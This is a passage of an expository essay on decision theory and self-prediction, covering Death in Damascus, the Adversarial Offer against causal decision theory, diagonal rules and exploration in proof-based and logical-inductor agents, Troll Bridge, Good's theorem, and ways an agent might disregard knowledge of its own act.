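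This is a good answer to Egan's objection as he states it, but the agent still has to act at the equilibrium. Armendt says the agent then faces a tie and may pick either act. Arntzenius holds that a rational person ends deliberation with the equilibrium probabilities, and that decision theory evaluates those probabilities rather than the act that follows. He admits this view is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's version, which involves a similar process of deliberation.

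Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death* that if deliberation ends in exact indecision, something else has to break the tie. It matters what this is, because the predictor may be able to predict it. Suppose the man in Damascus can pay a fee worth 1 to let the toss of an unpredictable coin choose the city. This gives him a 50% chance of living, so it is worth 49 after the fee. At the equilibrium, he values each city at 50, so he refuses the coin. But he also believes that he has only a 10% chance of living, whether he goes to Aleppo or stays. An evidential decision theorist would therefore value refusing at 10 and pay for the coin.

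Indecision can also be dangerous. Schwarz imagines that Death finds the man only 60% of the time, and that Death's sister is watching and will kill him at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. If he commits to a city, he has a 40% chance of living. But neither city is ratifiable, and the sister's threat is the same in both, so comparing them still leads him towards the indecision that gets him killed. Arntzenius excludes predictors that react abruptly to the agent's probabilities, arguing that the laws of physics are probably continuous. That might rule out a sister who reacts to the slightest doubt, but not one who becomes gradually more likely to kill him as he becomes less sure.

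### The Adversarial Offer

The man in Damascus can't avoid his meeting with Death, so his poor prospects may not be due to the theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where the agent can walk away. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

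Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller made a mistake. On average, he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He would do better to buy nothing, as an evidential decision theorist does.

A causal decision theorist reasons that his choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Similarly, box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. Adding the two together gives

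(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The probabilities that the boxes are full add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. The buyer therefore always expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box.

These probabilities concern the seller's prediction, but they usually depend on what the buyer expects to do. Suppose that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two choices. The buyer's act probabilities then lead to these values:

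| What the buyer expects to do | Value of buying box 1 | Value of buying box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 for certain | −$0.25 | $1.625 |
| Buy box 2 for certain | $1.625 | −$0.25 |
| Buy either box, equally likely | $0.6875 | $0.6875 |
| Buy neither for certain | $1.625 | $1.625 |

No choice is ratifiable for the buyer. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both seem worth more than they cost. Deliberation dynamics would make him equally likely to buy either box, but each would then seem worth about $0.69 more than its price. He would buy one, and would lose $0.25 on average if the seller could predict which with 75% accuracy.

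Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision that turns this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and he expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An evidential decision theorist who knew on Monday that he would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would pay as well. The buyer's prediction is accurate and saves him five cents on average, and his loss comes from the decision he predicts.

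In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed describes a related case. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already forecast which box the agent will eventually take. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. According to Ahmed, a causal decision theorist turns down the $1,000 and gains nothing by doing so.

### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

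The scheme works even if the seller can predict a causal decision theorist only slightly better than chance. If she correctly predicts the buyer's choice 55% of the time, she can put $2.20 in the other box instead of $3. The box he buys then holds 0.45 × $2.20 = $0.99 on average, and he pays $1 for it. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

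The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to take. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer makes at least $0.50 on average. But under causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box that looks best, so a buyer can follow the theory without tossing one. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw the buyer use a coin. The buyer would then have a causal reason not to toss it, and would be back in the original problem.

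Others might accept that the scheme is possible but deny that losing money in it counts against the theory. Causal decision theorists already accept that an agent in Newcomb's problem may want to commit to taking one box before the predictor has observed it, and then want to take both boxes afterwards, because its influence over the boxes has changed. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer sees Tuesday's choice differently on Tuesday only because it has become his present choice.

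A defender could also change the theory so that the buyer follows the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then turn down the chance to cancel. But if there were no Monday decision, he would still buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. The change would also make his choices depend on irrelevant earlier ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has his brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have chosen before his first decision, he takes one box only because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

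The most promising change is to let the buyer keep several sets of probabilities instead of one. Box 1 might be probably empty according to one set, and box 2 according to another. If he judges each purchase by the set that is worst for it, both boxes look like bad bargains and he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because this gets him $1,000 more under every set. The drawback is that he may turn down two bets even when he knows one of them must win, which many theorists consider irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to the orthodox theory, but they allow that a theory modified in this way could survive it.

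### Whether the probability or the theory is at fault

One can test whether an act probability is responsible for a loss by changing it and seeing whether the loss goes away. In the case of the two bills, an evidential decision theorist can score taking the $10 if that act has any probability above zero, though the score may not be sensible. A causal decision theorist can score it even at probability zero. Certainty of not taking the $10 therefore does harm only when combined with a theory that divides by the probability of the act.

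With the friendly predictor, a causal decision theorist's initial probability of taking the left box determines whether they get $5 or $10. If that probability is low, they take the right box. An evidential decision theorist with the same initial probability would take the left box, because they compare $10 given left with $5 given right. The causal decision theorist uses their self-prediction to form beliefs about what the boxes contain, then treats the contents as fixed when comparing the acts. This also causes the changes of mind in Damascus.

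The buyer's loss does not depend on his act probabilities, because the argument that some box looks worth at least $0.50 uses only his probabilities for the seller's prediction, and works for any that add up to 1. A buyer without act probabilities, as Spohn and Levi recommend, would still buy a box if he had probabilities for her prediction. Levi would presumably reject the case as he rejects Newcomb's problem, but that doesn't give the buyer a better way to choose. So stopping an agent from predicting itself could let it score the $10 again, but would not by itself keep it from buying the box.

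## Rules that stop an agent from predicting itself

There is always a proof of what a program will do, but a designer can give the program a rule that keeps it from finding that proof before it chooses. Under the diagonal rule, the program looks for a proof that it will not do some act and, if it finds one, does that act.

If the proof system is sound, the diagonal rule never forces the agent to take the $5. The rule looks reckless because an agent that proved it would not take the $5 would have to take it, but a sound system can't produce that proof. If it did, the agent would take the $5, and the system would have proved something false. By the same argument, the system can't prove that the agent won't take the $10. Nor can it prove that the agent *will* take the $5, since it could then prove that the agent won't take the $10. Scriven's contrary chooser makes predictions about himself come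 out false, whereas an agent with the diagonal rule never derives such a prediction.

### The rule with an oracle

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the rule to an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The agent uses the oracle to find out in one step whether a statement has a proof of any length. It then chooses as follows:

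1. If the system proves that the agent will not do some act, the agent does that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act A, it finds a number U such that the system proves "if the agent does A, the world returns U".
3. It does the act with the largest U.

Slepnev, who developed the idea with Nesov, calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

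In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world program alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it also proved the spurious statement "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing". One box can't yield both $1,000,000 and nothing, so the system could prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the two genuine values, and the agent takes one box.

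Slepnev's 2010 agent searched for proofs up to a maximum length, which its designer had to choose arbitrarily. The new agent needs no limit, and if its proof system shows that an act is best, the agent always does it. This guarantee depends on the proof system being sound. The system can't prove that the agent will find only the genuine values, as the discussion under Slepnev's post confirms.

### Whether an agent needs the rule

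Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, asks whether any other approach would work. The agents in the paper also have an oracle. For each act, they go through a list of possible payoffs and record the first one they can prove the act would yield. If such an agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove any payoff for taking it, so it would record the first one on the list.

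Suppose the agent tests possible payoffs for each bill, starting with $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill. If there were a proof that it won't take the $10, it would record $0 for that bill and take the $5, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

Suppose each list starts with a made-up value higher than any real payoff. The agent can prove that an act yields this value only if it can prove that it won't do the act. But it would then choose the act for its high value, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and the agent goes on to find the real payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, the only search orders that guarantee the best result are those that start every list with such a value or with the highest possible payoff.

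According to a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, agents with an oracle don't need the diagonal rule, but this is true only of the rule as a separate step. An agent that searches from the highest payoff down gets the same protection from its search. According to notes under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a proof that one such agent chooses optimally should also work for an agent with the explicit rule.

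Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, implies a similar rule, so the rule doesn't have to be added as a separate assumption. In a simple version, the agent has a set of probability distributions and, like the cautious buyer in the Adversarial Offer, judges each act by the lowest expected value that any of them gives. To evaluate taking the $10, it considers only the distributions under which it might do so. If it is certain that it won't, there are no such distributions, and by the usual mathematical convention the greatest lower bound of an empty set is infinite. The agent therefore rates taking the $10 as infinitely good and takes it, so its certainty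 was mistaken. This argument depends on planning for the worst case, so it doesn't support the rule for someone who rejects that way of choosing.

### The rule without an oracle

No real agent has an oracle, so Nesov also describes a version with a limited search. In Newcomb's problem, the genuine proofs the agent should find use only the world program, so their length doesn't depend on how the agent works. If the agent checks shorter proofs first, it will have found the genuine ones after some number of steps, N, and can then decide. It has to avoid predicting itself only until then. So before comparing payoffs, it runs its proof search for N steps, and if it finds a prediction about its act, it does the opposite.

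This stops the agent from proving its own act within N steps, but it could still find a spurious statement in that time. Nesov prevents this by having the agent run the protective search for a larger number of steps, M. In Newcomb's problem, the argument goes as follows:

1. Within N steps, the agent finds a proof that one box yields $1,000,000. This proof is no longer than L.
2. Suppose that within N steps it could also find a proof that one box yields nothing. This proof would also be no longer than L.
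3. Joining the two proofs and adding a few lines would give a proof that the agent does not take one box. This proof would be a little longer than 2L.
4. If M is large enough to cover all proofs of that length, the agent would find this proof during the protective search, and so would take one box.
5. The system would then have proved something false. If it is sound, the spurious proof in step 2 can't exist.

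The larger bound can require much more computation. If L is 1,000 symbols, M has to cover proofs of slightly more than 2,000 symbols. For an agent that tries every possible string of symbols in turn, doubling the length roughly squares the number of strings. If it could check every string up to length L in a million steps, it would need about a trillion steps for every string up to 2L.

The designer also has to know L. A commenter called endoself objected that N is part of the agent's code, so raising N might make proofs about the agent longer and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in Newcomb's problem. The designer needs an L that is still large enough after M is chosen to match it.

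The rule still allows some kinds of prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", although it can't prove that it will cooperate.

### Rules for agents with probabilities

An agent that learns from experience can undervalue the $10 without proving anything, so it needs a different form of the rule. Demski's *Troll Bridge* arranges the options in a series that starts with the original rule:

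| The agent does act A if | What the rule is meant to secure |
|---|---|
| It proves that it won't do A | No proof about its own act before it chooses |
| It gives A a probability of zero | A defined conditional probability for every act |
| It gives A a probability below a small threshold ε | Some experience of every act |
| A random draw, which comes up with probability ε, selects A | Some experience of every act |

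The second rule prevents the division by zero in evidential decision theory. Benson-Tilsen points out that under one way of assigning probabilities to logical theories, the rule may raise an act's probability only to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than any ordinary positive number. The third rule makes the agent act against any prediction it is too sure of. If ε is 1%, an agent that is 99.5% sure it will take the $10 takes the $5 instead. Under the fourth rule, random exploration, the exceptions occur at random.

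Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows what exploration can fix. Its agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that runs a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements and treats the prices as the statements' probabilities. The agent uses these prices to estimate what each bill would be worth if it took that bill, then takes the one with the higher estimate.

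Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market and bets that the $10 would be worth less than the $5. The agent sees the low price for the $10 and takes the $5. The bets are conditional, so the market cancels those about the $10, which the agent didn't take. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, so it loses nothing and can do the same in every round.

If the agent sometimes takes the $10 at random, the trader making the bad bets loses money each time. The price of the $10 then rises, and the agent eventually takes the $10 nearly every time. One commenter suggested that it might be enough for the agent to *believe* at the start of each decision that it could take either bill. The reply was that the market cancels a conditional bet unless its condition comes true, so the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

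The risk from acting at random adds up over many decisions. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of randomly doing something disastrous each time it decides, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions.

Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that the agent can now take an action in two ways, deliberately or by exploring. These can have different consequences, as with the slip of the hand that tears a $10 bill. In particular, a predictor may foresee a deliberate choice but not a random one.

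Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore by choosing at random. If the agent almost always takes the $5, it gets about $105 each time. But when it explores and takes the $10, it gets about $110, because the prediction hasn't changed. The agent learns that the $10 is worth $5 more and starts to choose it deliberately. The predictor then comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with about $10 each time.

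The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, when the agent plays an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect the agent's random defections, so they earn the agent a high reward. The agent learns to defect and its opponent follows, which leaves both worse off. In both examples, the agent learns from exploration to treat the prediction as fixed, much as causal decision theory does.

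An earlier proposal, in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, was meant to avoid real randomness. The agent would only *suppose*, when calculating, that a program choosing at random might have replaced it. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. Suppose the original agent takes both boxes, and each copy has an independent 2% chance of replacement. The predictor's copy then takes one box 1% of the time, whatever the other copy does. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent still takes both. The proposal would work if both copies were always replaced together, but Slepnev thought this assumption unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where the copies are separate players.

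### Troll Bridge

The diagonal rule can also lead an agent that respects proofs to make a new mistake. In *Troll Bridge*, whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and being blown up −10.

The agent follows the second rule in the table, so if it gives either crossing or staying put a probability of zero, it does that act. Otherwise, it does whichever act has the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. It is certain of anything it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule.

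A sound system never triggers that rule, so it seems that the agent could safely cross. But let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable and that I cross.
2. I am certain of what I can prove, so if crossing has any chance of happening, I expect to get −10 from it. I expect 0 from staying, so I can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
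3. I must therefore have crossed because I gave crossing a probability of zero.
4. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would get it blown up, and it stays where it is.

The agent refuses to cross because the proof makes it certain of an explosion, however small it thought the chance of an inconsistency in its logic was. If it were just being careful because it can't prove that its logic is consistent, it would weigh the risk, and with these payoffs it would cross if it thought an explosion was less than 50% likely. Instead, it would give up the chance of gaining 10 even if an explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001.

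The rule fails here because it depends on a conflict between two proofs. In Newcomb's problem, a spurious statement contradicts a genuine one, and together they trigger the rule. On the bridge, the genuine statement would be that crossing yields 10. The agent can't prove this without first proving that the zero-probability rule never applies, so nothing contradicts B.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. *Troll Bridge* describes an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor and crosses deliberately for a long time. Then it finds the proof and stops crossing, even though it gained 10 from every deliberate crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs may keep crossing forever if it starts out optimistic enough.

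A commenter on the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that its logic is consistent. But only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player has to work out what a move would lead to before judging it insane. If she starts by assuming that only an insane player would make the move, she may reject it just because she expects to reject it.

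The troll is also arguably unfair, since it punishes the agent's reasons and not just its act. This makes the case less relevant to ordinary choices, and Demski doesn't expect it to be common. He uses it to test theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently, and the agent's certainty about the explosion is a poor answer to that question even if the troll is unfair. He calls the result a catch-22 because an agent that ranks acts by what it can prove about them needs the diagonal rule to keep out spurious proofs, but the rule makes another harmful proof possible.

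In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) looks for an agent that crosses the bridge while still being certain of whatever it proves. He notes that an easy way to get one is to evaluate acts by a separate account of what would happen, as causal decision theory does, rather than by supposing that the agent does the act and seeing what follows. The designer then has to supply that account.

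### An agent that may know its own act

In an early forum discussion of these agents, one commenter objected that the ban on self-prediction was a serious limitation and that nobody had shown it to be necessary. He proposed an agent that could know its act in advance. It chooses in three steps:

1. It goes through the world program and finds every sub-program that it can prove gives the same output as itself.
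2. It replaces each of these with a blank.
3. It fills the blanks with each possible act in turn, runs the altered world program, and does the act with the best result.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds both places where the world program runs it. Filling both with "one box" gives $1,000,000, and filling both with "two boxes" gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Knowing its choice in advance wouldn't change these results. The agent never uses a material conditional, so it can't conclude that taking both boxes yields a fortune from the fact that it won't take both.

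Slepnev replied that he had already considered much the same idea. In his version, the agent searches for a formula that gives the world's result for each act and that provably matches what the world returns. But many formulas match, and the agent may find a bad one first, such as "the result is $1,000, whatever the agent does". It would then see no difference between the acts and might take both boxes, in which case it would get $1,000 and the formula would be correct.

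The commenter's agent can fail in a similar way, even though it starts from the real world program. Suppose the world pays the agent the value of whichever bill it takes. The world also contains an unrelated sub-program that always returns 5, and the world would deduct $20 if that sub-program returned 10. If the agent proves that it gives the same output as the sub-program, it replaces both with blanks. It then calculates that filling both blanks with 5 yields $5 and filling both with 10 yields $10 − $20 = −$10, so it takes the $5. Its output matches the sub-program's, so the proof was correct. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if the agent searches for long enough. Self-prediction leads the agent to treat the sub-program as part of itself.

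The commenter next suggested trying the formulas in every order and keeping the best result. But the outcome would depend on which order the agent tried first, and he withdrew the idea.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers only agents that rank acts by provable material conditionals, so it doesn't settle whether the ban is necessary. The paper accepts that, in a simple world, one can find the right values by replacing the agent with other programs and seeing what each would get. It studies the conditionals anyway because it aims to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning. An agent that relies on substitution also has to recognise its copies, and it can make a mistake in doing so.

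## Whether useless self-knowledge can simply be ignored

The rules that keep an agent from predicting itself all have drawbacks, and they may be unnecessary. People often learn useless facts without making worse choices. Someone who overhears a football score while deciding where to eat just goes on deciding. An agent that learns which bill it will take could presumably ignore that fact too, and compare the $5 with the $10 as it would have anyway.

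Economists have a general argument for this view. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues explain that in standard models of rational choice, free information never has a negative expected value. A particular piece of information may mislead someone, but information that changes what people do improves their results on average, and anyone who finds it useless can ignore it. If this applies to information about one's own act, an agent can't expect to lose by learning what it will do.

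### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this result in 1967. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, also lists earlier arguments for it by Charles Peirce and Frank Ramsey. Suppose an agent will do one of several acts, and U(A, s) is the value of doing act A when the world is in state s. Before choosing, the agent will receive a free signal, e. Let B be the act it would choose without the signal. The value of information is what the agent expects to gain by receiving the signal first, and the proof that it can't be negative is short:

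1. Without the signal, the agent does B and expects Σ P(s) × U(B, s), where the sum covers the states.
2. With the signal, it does whichever act is best according to the updated probabilities P(s | e). B is still available, so the agent expects at least Σ P(s | e) × U(B, s).
3. Before the signal comes, the agent doesn't know what it will be. It averages the amount in step 2 over the possible signals, weighting each by its probability P(e).
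4. For each state, P(e) × P(s | e) summed over the signals is just P(s). The average in step 3 is therefore the amount in step 1, so the agent expects at least as much with the signal as without it.

Step 2 contains the idea of ignoring. An agent that did B whatever the signal was would get exactly what it expected without one.

For example, suppose one of two boxes contains $10, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the left one. Without a tip, the agent opens the left box and expects $6. If it gets a tip that is correct 80% of the time, it follows the tip and expects $8. If the tip is correct only 55% of the time, the left box remains the better choice even when the tip points to the right one. The agent then opens the left box regardless of the tip and still expects $6, so the tip is useless but does no harm.

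The proof makes several assumptions, and there are ordinary cases in which each of them fails:

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The acts and their payoffs are the same with and without the signal | A reader who has seen the last page enjoys the murder mystery less |
| The signal doesn't depend on which act the agent does | The signal is the agent's own act |
| The agent updates by conditioning, and its evidence reliably distinguishes the possibilities | Someone looks at a white wall under a red light and concludes that it is red |
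| Nobody reacts to what the agent knows | A blackmailer's threat works only on someone who has read his letter |

Das adds that Good's argument also requires the agent to have precise probabilities, which the cautious buyer in the Adversarial Offer did not have.

In Das's own example, a woman is about to look at a wall that she is 99% sure is red. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is white but lit to look red. On some theories of evidence, she will learn in either case that the wall is red. She knows in advance that conditioning on this will make her certain that it is red.

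Suppose somebody will then offer her a bet that wins $1 if the wall is red and loses $200 if it is white. By her present beliefs, the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $200 = −$1.01, so she would refuse it if she hadn't looked. After looking, she would accept it whatever colour the wall is. Looking therefore costs her $1.01 on average, by her present estimate.

Das shows that the same thing can happen even if her evidence is always true, as long as she can fail to notice that she hasn't learned something. In his second case, she is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood, and she splits the remaining 1% equally between only the colour being fake and only the smell being fake. If one of them is fake, she learns only the other fact, doesn't realise that anything is missing, and becomes about 99.5% sure that the wall is both. If neither is fake, she becomes 100% sure, so her confidence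 rises in all three cases.

To ignore useless facts, an agent has to be able to tell that they are useless. The woman can't protect herself by ignoring bad evidence, because by the time she has it, it no longer looks bad. The agent with the two bills has a similar problem. Once it has used the fact that it will take the $5 to derive "if I take the $10, I get nothing", that fact seems highly relevant.

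### When the signal is one's own act

If the signal is the agent's own act, the proof fails at step 2. Suppose the agent learns that it will not do B. It may still be able to do B, but if it does, what it learned was false. So it can't both receive a true signal and act exactly as it would have without one. Step 2 needs the value of doing B given that the agent won't do B, which different agents calculate differently. An evidential decision theorist who uses the ratio formula gets 0/0, while an agent that relies on material conditionals can derive any value.

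A causal decision theorist does have a value for B, but he may never be able to get it. For example, the man in Damascus thinks he is equally likely to flee to Aleppo or stay, so each city is worth 50 to him. If he learned for free that he would choose Aleppo, staying in Damascus would be worth 90 to him, and if he learned that he would stay, Aleppo would be worth 90. By the calculation in the proof, the news is therefore worth 90 − 50 = 40. But if he reacts by going to the other city, the news was false. Death's appointment book still lists the city he ends up in 90% of the time, so he has only a 10% chance of living.

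Good's theorem would apply to news about the man's past. Suppose the predictor filled in the book by noting which city the man was inclined towards weeks ago, and noted it correctly 90% of the time. If the man learns what his inclination was, he can go to the other city without making the news false, and he then has a 90% chance of living. The theorem applies because his inclination weeks ago doesn't depend on what he does now. It can therefore cover much of what people know about themselves, including evidence that makes one choice more likely than another, but not a true report of the choice itself.

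The theorem doesn't settle whether the agent with the two bills can ignore what it knows. The simpler idea behind the theorem, that the agent could just put the fact aside, might still be right. To judge that, we have to know what putting a fact aside involves.

### Three ways to ignore a fact

Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, distinguishes several meanings of "ignoring" and "ignorance". In what he calls weak disregard, a person knows something but makes no use of it. His example is a rule of thumb called take-the-best. Someone choosing between two flats might compare the rents first and look at other features only if the rents are equal. If one flat is cheaper, she takes it, regardless of which one has a balcony.

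In strong disregard, a person reasons as if the fact were false. A physicist calculating how fast a ball rolls down a slope may assume there is no friction, although she knows there is. Finally, a person may be ignorant because she has no belief about the matter.

Judges rely on weak disregard when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible testimony, but many institutions don't trust people to do this. Researchers who test a drug usually keep doctors and patients from learning who received it, which Kornhauser attributes largely to evidence that consciously trying to ignore information doesn't remove all its effects. Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the panel doesn't learn who is playing. The diagonal rule is more like the screen than the judge's instruction, because it keeps the agent from finding a proof of its act.

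Strong disregard leads to a contradiction in the case of the two bills if the agent keeps what it knows about its own code. To find out what the $10 is worth, the agent assumes that it takes the $10. If it has read its code and still uses the knowledge that the code takes the $5, it can derive anything. The physicist avoids this problem because she also leaves out whatever would bring friction back into her calculation, such as the roughness of the slope.

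The agent would have to leave something out too, and the result depends on what it leaves out. It could assume that its gripper malfunctions, in which case the bill might tear. Or it could assume that its code is different, in which case a predictor that has read the code might have acted differently. So an agent needs to know both which fact to assume false and what else to change as a result.

### Giving up the belief

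Levi's solution is the third kind of ignorance. Before an agent can deliberate, it has to "contract" any belief that rules out one of its options, which means giving up the belief without adopting the opposite one. The agent is then open-minded again about which bill it will take.

Rabinowicz finds this puzzling, because an agent that starts to deliberate still has its old evidence for the belief.

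One possible answer comes from Levi's general view of inquiry. Levi holds that we should judge any change of belief as we judge other choices, by whether it is the best available option given the goals of the inquiry. On this view, an agent doesn't need evidence against a belief to give it up, and being unable to deliberate while holding it could be reason enough.

This may justify giving up the belief, but it doesn't show how the agent can avoid forming the belief again. Suppose the agent has inferred from what it knows about its preferences that it will take the $10. If it gives up only that conclusion, it can infer it again. It can't give up the belief that it prefers more money, or that $10 is more than $5, because these are its reasons for taking the $10. So it has to stop being sure that it will choose what it prefers. Levi would presumably accept this, since he denies that a deliberating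 agent can be certain that it will choose rationally.

To ignore a prediction it made by reading its own code, an agent would have to stop believing that the code is its own or that it read the code correctly. But in Newcomb's problem, it may need those beliefs to recognise that the predictor has run a copy of it.

An agent can also recover the ignored belief from his other probabilities. Suppose the man in Damascus is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, and so thinks there is an 82% chance that Death's book names Aleppo. If he gives up only the first belief, he can recover it from the second, since (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. He therefore has to give up his opinion about the book too, as Levi would accept. But then he has no estimate of where Death will look for him, which is what he most wants to know, so ignoring a useless belief can require giving up a useful one.

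The agent would also need a reason to start giving up its belief. Levi allows that someone who is certain they won't do an act may still think it would be better. Such a person has a good reason to reconsider. But an agent that has already derived "if I take the $10, I get nothing" doesn't think taking the $10 would be better, so it sees no point in reconsidering.

### Keeping the belief away from the choice

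Rabinowicz describes a way to save Levi's and Spohn's position without having the agent lose any beliefs. He notes that many cognitive scientists think the mind consists of partly separate systems, or modules. One module might estimate how likely things are, while another makes choices. The choosing module needs some of those estimates, such as the likely results of each act, but perhaps not the predictions of its own choice. On this reading, the agent still believes that it will take the $5 but has no access to that belief while it is choosing.

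Spohn made a similar suggestion in 1978. The philosopher Howard Sobel, in a comment that Rabinowicz reports, thought it was common sense in fashionable terminology. People who are deciding what to do aren't wondering what they will do. But if a friend interrupts and asks, they may start wondering and find that they already have an opinion. Sobel thought that only someone defending a theory would claim the opinion began when the friend asked.

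Rabinowicz himself doubts that the mind needs such a barrier, because he thinks act probabilities do no harm. But the agent with the two bills gives us a reason to want one. It chooses badly because it uses a prediction of its own act when comparing the bills, and a barrier could prevent this.

However, the barrier would have to block more than the prediction. The estimating module has the prediction that the agent will take the $5. If it compares acts using material conditionals, it may derive that taking the $10 yields nothing and pass this to the choosing module as an ordinary fact about payoffs. The choosing module would then take the $5 without ever receiving the prediction.

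Jurors can have the same trouble. Suppose a juror hears a confession and concludes from it that the knife is in the river. The judge then tells her to disregard the confession. She may do so sincerely and still convict the defendant because she is sure about the knife. To disregard the confession completely, she has to work out which of her other beliefs came from it.

### Knowledge that is just "lying around"

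Nesov defended a similar position in the forum discussion with the commenter who wanted an agent that may know its own act. He saw nothing wrong with having knowledge of the decision "lying around", although the commenter assumed that it is a problem for agents that choose by searching for proofs. Nesov thought the problem arises when an agent uses this knowledge to construct the decision, for example by doing something in order to fulfil a prediction, because it then no longer chooses the act for its effects. In his view, the diagonal rule breaks any such connection between what the agent knows and what it decides, which makes it easier to prove that the agent chooses for the right reasons.

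The commenter replied that an agent that proved it would take one box could then prove something absurd about taking both, such as that doing so would yield $10 billion. The agent would then change its mind, making its first proof false. Nesov answered that this can't happen if the proof system is sound. If such a system proves that the agent will take one box, any absurd claim that determines the agent's choice must lead it to take one box, such as a claim that taking both would lose it $300, so the agent keeps to the proven decision but makes it for a stupid reason.

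Nesov is right that knowledge can harm a decision only by affecting it, so a designer has to keep self-predictions from affecting the choice. It is harder to say how. Suppose a reasoner believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. As soon as it believes that it will take the $5, it also believes the material conditional "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it compares the bills using whatever conditionals it believes, it can't ignore the prediction, because some of those conditionals follow from it.

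A program with limited time doesn't draw every consequence of what it knows, so it may choose before it reaches a harmful one. But then only the order of its reasoning protects it, and Slepnev's examples showed that a spurious proof can be shorter than a genuine one.

A better method would be to record where each belief came from. The agent could mark "if I take the $10, I get $10" as following from the world program, and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as following from a prediction of its own act. It could keep both beliefs but use only the first to choose. This would build weak disregard into the way the agent compares acts, so it wouldn't need to notice a harmful fact and then set it aside. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed a related rule that removes an agent's predictions of its choice from its deliberation about that choice.

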